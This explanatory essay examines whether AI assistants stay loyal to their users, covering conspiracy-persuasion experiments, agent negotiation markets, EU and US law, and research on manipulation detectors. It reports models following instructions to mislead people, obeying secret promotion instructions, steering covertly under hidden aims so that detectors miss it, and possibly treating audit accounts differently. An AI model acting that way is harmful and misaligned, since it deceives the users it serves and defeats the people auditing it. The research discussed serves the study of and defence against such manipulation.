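An AI can rebut old conspiracy theories relatively easily because people have spent years collecting evidence against them. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the method within days of the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Belief fell by about 7 points compared with an unrelated chat, and by about 6 compared with a plain list of the known facts. After the attack on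 Trump, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the AI argued less from evidence, asked more questions and more often urged people to wait before drawing conclusions. An assistant may therefore be able to help people reason about a rumour that it can't yet disprove.

The later effects were less consistent. Two months later, people who had discussed the first attempt on Trump's life with the AI had about half the odds of believing that the truth about a second attempt would stay hidden from most people. The conversations about Kirk had no significant effect on beliefs about a church shooting a few weeks later, but the same people scored about 3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues report in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* that the approach also works on some very old prejudices.

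In all these experiments, the researchers chose which side the AI argued. Someone who believes a rumour and asks her own assistant about it may have a different conversation, especially if the assistant's training rewarded agreement.

### The same skill in reverse

For *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the AI to argue either for or against the theory. The models had permission to lie, except where noted in the table.

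| Model | Change when arguing for the theory (points) | Change when arguing against it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, the AI was not consistently better at changing people's minds when it argued for the truth, though arguing against a theory more often produced very large changes. Unlike the other models, GPT-5.2 usually ignored the instruction to promote the theory and argued against it, so belief in the theory fell by 14 points. Providers can therefore build models that resist this kind of misuse, but the results for the other three recent models show that they don't always do so.

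Telling GPT-4o to be accurate reduced its ability to mislead by about two thirds. Some of what remained came from *paltering*, or using true statements to create a false impression, as in the insurance advice that frightened Nadia.

Participants were poor judges of which AI was helping them. In the experiments with the first two versions of GPT-4o, they thought the AI that promoted the theory argued better and gave them more new information. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users were harder to persuade. Someone who has used one assistant for years might both trust AI more and use it often, so it isn't clear how well she would resist its influence.

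After the AI had promoted a theory, a second conversation corrected its false claims and left participants believing the theory less than they had at the start. This is a good reason to consult a second assistant from another provider. But the researchers made the correction immediately and told participants that the AI had misled them, whereas Nadia would first have to suspect that something was wrong.

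### Who should supply the guard?

Xu, Tamò-Larrieux and Rossi (2025), in *Acceptability of AI Assistants for Privacy*, asked people what they would accept from an assistant that learned their privacy preferences and answered companies' requests for their data. They held one discussion with about a dozen experts, mostly lawyers, and four with 26 potential users recruited through a Dutch law faculty. The participants were too few and too similar to show how common any opinion is, but their reasons are informative.

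The participants liked the idea of never reading another privacy notice. But the users also wanted to approve the assistant's decisions, which would use up some of the time it saved. Nobody could name an ideal supplier. All the groups strongly distrusted large technology companies because of their record on privacy. The users thought that start-ups were too small and likely to sell to those companies, and that charities would depend on their funders. Most experts preferred a public body, but people in every group worried that a government might use the assistant for surveillance or make choices on citizens' behalf. Some users eventually decided that a commercial assistant under European oversight was the most realistic option.

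The groups also disagreed about payment. The experts wanted a free service, comparable to public healthcare, because selling privacy protection could create a "privacy divide". The users preferred a free basic version with paid extras, and suggested monthly prices from €0.99 to €15. They also feared that a single assistant could gain a monopoly over people's personal information. One expert warned that if everyone came to rely on such assistants, refusing to use one would no longer be realistic.

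Even a perfectly loyal privacy assistant would have limits. Xu and colleagues point out that European law lets companies process some data without consent, so an assistant that refuses consent can't prevent that processing. The assistant would also do little to protect third parties such as Owen.

### When one agent is better than the other

Protection gets more complicated when the other side has an assistant too. In December 2025, Anthropic ran a market in which AI agents bought and sold 69 employees' belongings. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Each person's agent then had $100 to spend and negotiated without consulting its owner again. In the version of the market where the employees actually exchanged the goods, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

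Anthropic also ran three other versions without exchanging any goods. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting either Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The employees didn't know about this difference. Comparing sales of the same item, Anthropic estimated that an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference was more than a tenth of the average price, which was about $20. In one case, the same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

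The stronger agent's advantage therefore came at the expense of the person with the weaker one, who largely failed to notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, people rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that chance could easily produce. The survey found no sign that people with the weaker agent felt cheated, though it was too small to rule out a modest difference in satisfaction.

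Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference either, so Nadia probably couldn't make up for a weak model with tougher instructions. Anthropic notes that Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) also found that larger models negotiate better, but that Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found that people's instructions do affect the result.

This was a small, friendly market among colleagues, run by a company that sells both models. The agents could also be naive. The one that bought the folding bike had said in its advert that it could spend up to $100. A professional seller's agent would presumably use such information. Anthropic also warns that businesses may learn to design offers that attract agents, or hide instructions in those offers that make an agent act against its user.

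### If everyone had a good one

By Anthropic's estimates, a better model for the seller would raise the price by $2.68, and a better model for the buyer would lower it by $2.45, so the effects would almost cancel out if both upgraded. If each person paid a dollar for the upgrade, both would be worse off than if neither had bought it, though neither would want to be the only one without it.

Agents can still make both sides better off by arranging deals that wouldn't otherwise happen. If a seller would accept $40 for a bike and a buyer would pay $80, a sale at any price in that range leaves them $40 better off in total, and haggling only decides how they split it. Many of the employees would probably never have got round to selling their old things, and 46% of those who answered the question said they would pay for a similar service.

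Good assistants for everyone would also help consumers deal with companies, which already have lawyers and pricing software. An assistant that reads an insurance contract for Nadia gives her help the insurer has had for decades, so the benefit doesn't cancel out in the same way.

When people compete for something scarce, however, better assistants mostly change who gets it. Suppose ten people apply for a flat, each with a 10% chance, and having an assistant makes an application count double. If one person has an assistant, her chance rises to 18% (2/11) and everyone else's falls to 9%. If all ten have one, they are back to 10%. If nine have one, the tenth person's chance is about 5% (1/19), roughly half what it would be if nobody had an assistant.

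Kapoor and colleagues suggest that users could tell their agents to deal only with agents of equal capability, which might slow an arms race. That could work when one neighbour sells another a bike. It would help less when a homeowner is dealing with the only insurer willing to cover the house. People with strong agents might also refuse to deal with people who have weak ones.

### Can people keep their share?

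AI systems with aims of their own might also compete with people for money and influence. Paul Christiano (2019), an AI alignment researcher, discusses a hopeful idea about this contest in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. The name comes from a proof about games in which an extra move can never hurt. The second player can't have a guaranteed winning strategy in such a game, because the first player could make any move and then use that strategy.

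Christiano assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI (one whose aims conflict with people's) could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people could use a similar one and gain about as much *flexible influence*, which is influence they can later use for whatever they decide they want. If people and their assistants hold 99% of the world's wealth and invest it as well as an AI that holds the other 1%, they keep their 99%. But if the AI's wealth grows by 10% a year and theirs by 5%, the AI catches up in just under a century.

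He assumed this for the sake of argument, and it can fail in several ways. The researcher Wei Dai objects that an assistant which respects its user's wishes will also respect her mistaken ones. Suppose Nadia insists on keeping her savings in cash because shares make her nervous. If her assistant obeys, she falls behind an AI that invests, but if it overrules her, she is no longer in control.

Christiano replies that an assistant should serve what she would want on reflection, which probably includes making money and staying in charge of it. Wei Dai suspects that he uses a narrow sense of "preferences" to argue that such an assistant is safe and a broad one to argue that it can compete. The disagreement matters because someone has to decide what counts as proper reflection, as with Nadia's holidays. Christiano himself worries that people may not understand or care about the long-term future,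 and may hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

Persuasion is one strategy that people may be unable to copy. An AI could frighten Nadia into giving up her savings, but her assistant can't do the same to an AI that has no such fears. Her assistant could protect her by warning her, provided it could recognise the attempt and she was willing to listen.

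Even if the assumption holds, people only keep the share they already have. Nadia's assistant could copy a rich investor's strategy but not his starting capital, so if both fortunes grew at the same rate, the ratio between them would stay the same. Someone without an assistant might be unable to copy the strategy, in which case her share would shrink.

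## What could keep an assistant loyal to its user?

An assistant that warns Nadia about an insurer's sales tactics might not warn her about its own provider's. *Loyalty* means that an assistant acts in its user's interest even when that conflicts with the interests of its provider or another party. Some proposals would require loyalty by law, while others rely on company rules, private hardware or outside inspection.

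### Treating providers like lawyers

Lawyers and doctors are *fiduciaries*, people who must put a client's interests before their own because the client has to confide in them and can't easily check their work. In 2016, the American legal scholar Jack Balkin argued that companies collecting a lot of personal data are in a similar position. He wanted the law to treat them as "information fiduciaries", with duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty.

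A duty of loyalty suits assistants well, because Nadia has asked hers to act for her. It would cover the case of the hotel that pays a $12 fee. Courts have traditionally made a disloyal agent hand over any secret profit, regardless of how much the client lost. Nadia could therefore claim the $12, although the worse hotel cost her only $5, and secret fees would stop being profitable if users found out about them. The duty would also cover the frightening insurance advice, even though every fact in it was true.

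Lina Khan, who later chaired the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and David Pozen objected in 2019 that company directors already owe duties to shareholders, and can't fully serve both shareholders and users if the company earns its money by influencing users. They also feared that the fiduciary label would make such companies look trustworthy and delay stronger measures, such as breaking them up. Balkin replied that directors must pursue profit within the law, so a legal duty to users would take priority. That resolves the conflict between legal duties, but a company would still want to interpret a vague duty narrowly, and few users would know enough to sue.

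More recent proposals apply these duties to AI. In 2023, Sebastian Benthall and David Shekman proposed a procedure for designing "fiduciary AI", in which designers identify whom a system serves, work out those people's best interests, and check the system for loyalty and care. Noam Kolt, who also co-wrote the proposal for agent advocates, has applied the law on human agents to AI agents. He warns that the usual ways of keeping agents honest, such as incentives and supervision, may work badly on software that acts very fast and for reasons that are hard to interpret.

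A law firm usually can't act for a buyer and a seller with opposing interests unless both agree. A provider whose assistants represent both sides, as Claude did in Anthropic's employee market, would face the same conflict.

### Would a ban on manipulation cover a $5 loss?

The European Union's AI Act has banned some forms of manipulation since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a), as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The technique must aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur,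 explains that the ban covers only practices that meet all of these conditions.

Suppose Nadia's assistant hides the fee that hotel Y pays and plays down hotel X, which she would otherwise have booked. That is arguably deceptive, but a $5 loss isn't significant harm. The Act's preamble mentions financial harm and harm that accumulates over time, so a lawyer might point to the $1,000 she loses over 200 choices. The article also covers harm to a group, and $5 from each of 10 million users is $50 million. A regulator could try either argument, but the preamble also protects ordinary lawful advertising and similar practices, and the ban would probably not cover steering her to a slightly worse hotel.

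The ban is stronger against accidental manipulation. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies even when nobody intends to manipulate, although its text includes the word "purposefully". The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* confirm that it covers general-purpose chatbots, and the Commission expects providers to build in safeguards before release. If an assistant learned to do serious harm through training on users' approval, its provider could not escape the ban just by showing that nobody had planned it.

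According to EPR's summary, Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities only if those vulnerabilities are due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. This ban too requires significant harm. Nadia's fear of burglary doesn't fit any of these categories, but an assistant that exploited a pensioner's confusion or a debtor's desperation might break the rule.

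The Commission adds that a system that avoids these bans can still break other laws. European consumer law already requires companies to disclose payments for a higher place in search results. It is less clear whether a single recommendation from an assistant counts as a search result.

### Europe's proposed rules for shopping agents

On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would deal with the hotel more directly. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10 would ban online interfaces likely to "deceive or manipulate consumers" and, unlike the AI Act, would not require significant harm. For infringements that affect much of the Union, the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

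Article 26 covers assistants that can make contracts for their users. According to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), a user would decide at the start whether to confirm every contract, only certain kinds, or none. If somebody pays the provider for proposing a contract, or the provider has a conflict of interest with the seller, the assistant would have to disclose this and get the user's confirmation, even if she had chosen to confirm none. Nadia's assistant could no longer book hotel Y while she slept without her knowing about the fee.

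Christoph Busch, a lawyer whose work the Commission's impact assessment draws on, says the disclosure duty should stop assistants from becoming "double agents", according to CIOtrends' *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*. The article also reports that the law firm Bristows questions whether a commission paid only after a completed sale counts as payment for *proposing* the contract. Meta plans to charge such a fee for purchases through Muse. The fee might still create a conflict of interest, which would trigger the same duty, but the final text should settle the point.

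Article 26 leaves out financial services, which would normally include Nadia's home insurance. Another change, the proposal's test for vulnerable consumers, might help her there because it includes people whose judgement is impaired by a "specific misfortune". A burglary could qualify if its effects were serious enough. But EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out that the Commission's impact assessment had favoured a general ban on personalised adverts that exploit vulnerabilities, and that the proposed article on such adverts doesn't contain one.

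The confirmation rule also relies on the user to protect herself. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, criticises the proposal as a whole for leaving users too much of the work. In the ebook experiment, most people who saw a warning and "Sponsored" labels still chose a sponsored book. Someone who has to approve 200 purchases may stop reading the disclosures.

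Technology companies opposed the EU's Digital Fairness Act before the Commission had written it. Goutbeek (2025), in *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, reports that Apple, Google, TikTok and others told the public consultation that existing law already covers the harms the act would address. Their argument is reasonable for hidden payments in search rankings, but the existing laws predate software that signs contracts for people.

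None of this is law yet. According to Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026), the proposal has no timetable. If the European Parliament and the member states approve it, the rules will apply 12 months after it enters into force. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) list AI agents among the subjects on which it remains to be shown that the proposal would protect consumers well.

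### Enforcement in the United States and China

The United States has no general ban on manipulation by AI, so the FTC relies on its power to stop unfair or deceptive business practices. To count as unfair, a practice must cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that other benefits don't outweigh. But under the FTC's 1980 policy, a small harm to many people can be substantial, so the $5 hotel loss fits this test better than the AI Act's.

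In 2023, FTC staff wrote in guidance, which created no new rule, that people should know if a chatbot is steering them to a product because of a commercial relationship. The agency can win large sums over manipulative design. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without proper consent and made cancelling difficult. But the settlement came more than two years after the FTC sued, and the agency's lawyers could examine screens that every customer saw, whereas a slant in an assistant's private advice would be much harder to prove.

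China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. A draft published by its internet regulator in December 2025 would have barred providers from using algorithmic manipulation, misleading information or "emotional traps" to induce unreasonable decisions. This ban was broad enough to include Nadia's insurance advice. But the draft covered services that imitate human personality and interact with users emotionally, so a businesslike assistant that only booked hotels might fall outside it. The Chinese government, which also controls political speech, would decide which influence counts as manipulation.

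### Seeing what the assistant knows

European data law lets Nadia see, correct and sometimes delete the data her provider holds about her. Deletion can limit steering by removing some of the knowledge that steering depends on. The EU's highest court has ruled that opinions and assessments of a person can be personal data, so she can usually ask for the provider's guesses about her as well as the facts she supplied.

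The right to take data to a competitor is narrower. European regulators read it as covering what a user provided, including records of her activity, but not what the company inferred. Nadia's old provider would not have to transfer its conclusions about her. California's privacy law has a similar gap. It lets people ask to see inferences about them, which it treats as personal information, but its right to delete covers only what a business collected from them.

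Owen has rights too. European law exempts Nadia's purely personal use of his messages, but not a company that processes them for its own purposes. But to answer his request, Meta might have to search millions of private accounts for the right Owen, and the results could reveal Nadia's secrets. Encryption that locked Meta out would protect them both from the company but could make his request impossible to fulfil.

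Even complete access wouldn't reveal how the assistant uses its knowledge. Nadia could read a correct note about the burglary without learning that it had influenced the insurance advice.

### What the companies promise

OpenAI's published Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The 2025 version forbids the assistant to steer a user "in pursuit of an agenda of its own", such as by selective emphasis or hiding relevant facts. It also forbids the model to pursue "revenue or upsell for OpenAI" as an end in itself. When instructions conflict, the model should put OpenAI's rules first, then the instructions of the developer who built the product, then the user's.

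In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude not to influence people with techniques that "exploit psychological weaknesses". Claude generally trusts Anthropic most, then businesses that build products with Claude, then users. Those businesses may restrict how Claude helps users but may not turn it against them. Claude should also give Anthropic's own interests no special weight in its advice.

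The insurance advice would violate both documents. But neither puts the user's instructions first, partly for good reasons. A travel site can reasonably tell an assistant to discuss only the hotels it sells. It is hard to distinguish such restrictions from instructions to work against the user, and models seem to do this poorly. In the ebook experiment, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both followed secret instructions to promote books. Either their developers' rules allowed this or training hadn't made the models follow those rules. GPT-5.2 usually refused to promote conspiracy theories, which shows that training can sometimes make a model resist such instructions.

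A company can also change its rules, as OpenAI did when it removed its statement that partnerships didn't influence shopping results. Publishing a rule still has some legal value, because the FTC can treat a broken public promise as deception.

### Private computers and visible notes

An assistant that runs on Nadia's own device can keep her messages from its provider, though it usually uses a smaller model. *Confidential computing* is meant to offer similar privacy in the cloud. A special chip keeps data encrypted in memory and isolates it from the server's owner. The chip also signs a fingerprint of the software it is running. Nadia's phone checks this fingerprint against a published list and sends her data only if it finds a match. Apple has used roughly this kind of system, Private Cloud Compute, since 2024.

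This protects her from employees who read her messages and from advertisers who would buy them. In 2025, however, researchers extracted secret keys from such chips with equipment costing under $1,000, though they needed physical access to the server. More importantly, a sealed computer can still run a biased assistant. If the assistant's instructions favour hotel Y, it will recommend Y however private the conversation is. The fingerprint would help only if it covered the model and its instructions, and somebody had tested that exact version.

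Designers could also change how the assistant weighs its goals. Suppose it scores each option by adding half the fee to Nadia's benefit, then subtracts 10 points if the message is manipulative. A $12 fee adds 6 points, which is less than the penalty, but a $30 fee adds 15, which outweighs it. Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, argue that some requirements should be constraints that no gain elsewhere can offset. With such a constraint, the assistant would reject the manipulative message whatever the fee. Their argument is theoretical, and the constraint works only if the system can recognise manipulation.

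Another design lets users inspect and correct the user model, as Muse partly does with its memory files. This design would be more useful if each recommendation listed the notes behind it. Nadia could then see that her insurance advice drew on the burglary and ask for new advice that ignores that note. But the list would have to reflect what influenced the answer, and a language model's account of its own reasons can be wrong. The list would also omit preferences stored in the model's weights.

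### Do manipulation detectors work?

*The Hidden Puppet Master*, a study from March 2026, compared the results of several existing detectors with changes in people's beliefs. In the study, 1,035 people in the US and UK asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations the model had a hidden aim, such as getting the user to invest more. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

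The researchers then had GPT-4o score every conversation using methods from earlier work. They compared the scores with how far each person's belief moved in either direction. A correlation of 0 means no straight-line or ranked relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

| What the method looked for | Correlation with the size of belief change |
|---|---|
| Overall persuasiveness | 0.137 |
| Manipulation, using a courtroom method | 0.039 |
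| Deception | 0.007 |
| Truthfulness, authenticity and fairness, averaged | −0.021 |
| Mental manipulation | −0.022 |
| Any unethical persuasion strategy | −0.023 |

Only the first result was statistically significant, and a correlation of 0.137 corresponds to about 2% of the variation. The methods may still recognise manipulative language. *The Hidden Puppet Master* points out that such language doesn't always change a person's mind, and that subtler steering can do so without triggering a detector.

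Asking language models to predict the change directly worked better, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.46. Their predictions were still off by 14 to 17 points on average, and giving them the user's profile made little consistent difference. The study measured beliefs right after one chat and avoided high-stakes subjects, so the results might differ for months of advice about a job or a marriage.

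Google DeepMind similarly found that the number of manipulative tactics Gemini 3 Pro used did not consistently predict how successfully it changed people's beliefs or behaviour. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* covers nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, US and India, and the results differed between countries and between public policy, finance and health. A proper audit needs to count tactics and measure changes of mind, because counting tactics alone could give a good score to the assistant that influenced people most, and measuring only changes of mind would penalise honest arguments too.

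Detectors can also miss manipulation that somebody has deliberately arranged. In *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions*, Pi, Becker and Bettison (2025) told some AI assistants to lead users towards bad decisions in eight kinds of situation, with language models playing the users. A detector that answered yes or no flagged almost no honest assistants but missed 73% of the malicious ones. Rating manipulation from 0 to 10, with a threshold of 2, cut the misses to 20%, though a threshold that low might flag more honest assistants.

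The detector rated assistants as less manipulative when they planned their approach before the conversation, and simulated users resisted them less. Some agreed with the user's goal first, then gradually emphasised its risks. The project came out of a hackathon and involved no real people, so its exact rates matter less than the possibility that a capable manipulator is harder to detect.

### Warnings during the conversation

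A tool that detects manipulation can help a user even if it can't predict how much she will be influenced. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 488 people asked an AI with a harmful hidden aim for advice. Some used an interface that highlighted manipulative wording, named the tactic, and explained what hidden aim it might serve. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the AI's aim than those of people without this help.

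This result is much more encouraging than the one for "Sponsored" labels in the ebook experiment. The two studies measured different things, but explaining how an assistant is pushing the user, and towards what, probably helps more than labelling one product. Presentation also matters. The 12 people interviewed about an early version used short tags beneath suspicious messages but mostly ignored a panel that listed everything.

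However, every participant in the main experiment had a manipulative adviser, so the result doesn't show how often the warnings would make people distrust an honest one. And if Nadia's provider also supplied the warnings, it could leave out any about its own fees.

### What outsiders would need to see

Outside auditors can use test accounts that differ in one respect. For example, they could invent two users with identical histories, except that one has been burgled, and ask each user's assistant for insurance advice many times. To test whether fees bias an assistant's recommendations, they would have to ask it to choose among the same hotels both when one of them pays a fee and when none does.

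Suppose an assistant recommends hotel Y 50% of the time without the fee and 55% with it. Auditors would need about 800 requests with the fee and 800 without it for that gap to reach twice its standard error. If the assistant does this only to the 2% of users it considers susceptible, the average gap across all users falls to 0.1 percentage points, and auditors would need about 2 million requests in each group. If they knew which users to imitate, they would again need only about 800 in each. They therefore need permission to create accounts with detailed invented histories, including years of memory, and some idea of which traits the assistant responds to.

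Auditors also need the assistant's hidden instructions, a record of each update, and a list of who pays the provider. Without these, they may find that an assistant favours Y but not be able to tell whether Y paid or is just easier to book. They need legal protection as well, since terms of service may forbid fake accounts. Real users could donate their conversations, as they did for the study of ChatGPT's memories, but those would include messages from people like Owen.

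A provider might recognise test accounts and treat them better. Volkswagen similarly installed software in diesel cars that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Confidential computing could make this harder by proving that Nadia and the auditors are using the same version of the assistant, but that version could still behave differently if it detects signs of a test.

A regulator could also make the provider run the test on its real users. The assistant would ignore all payments for a randomly chosen 1% of people, and the provider would report how their choices, prices and later satisfaction differed from everyone else's. With 100 million users, the comparison group would have a million people, enough to reveal a very small average bias without anyone reading a private conversation. This would work for the hotel, where the provider can switch off the fee, but not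 for Nadia's lost taste for camping if no payment was involved.
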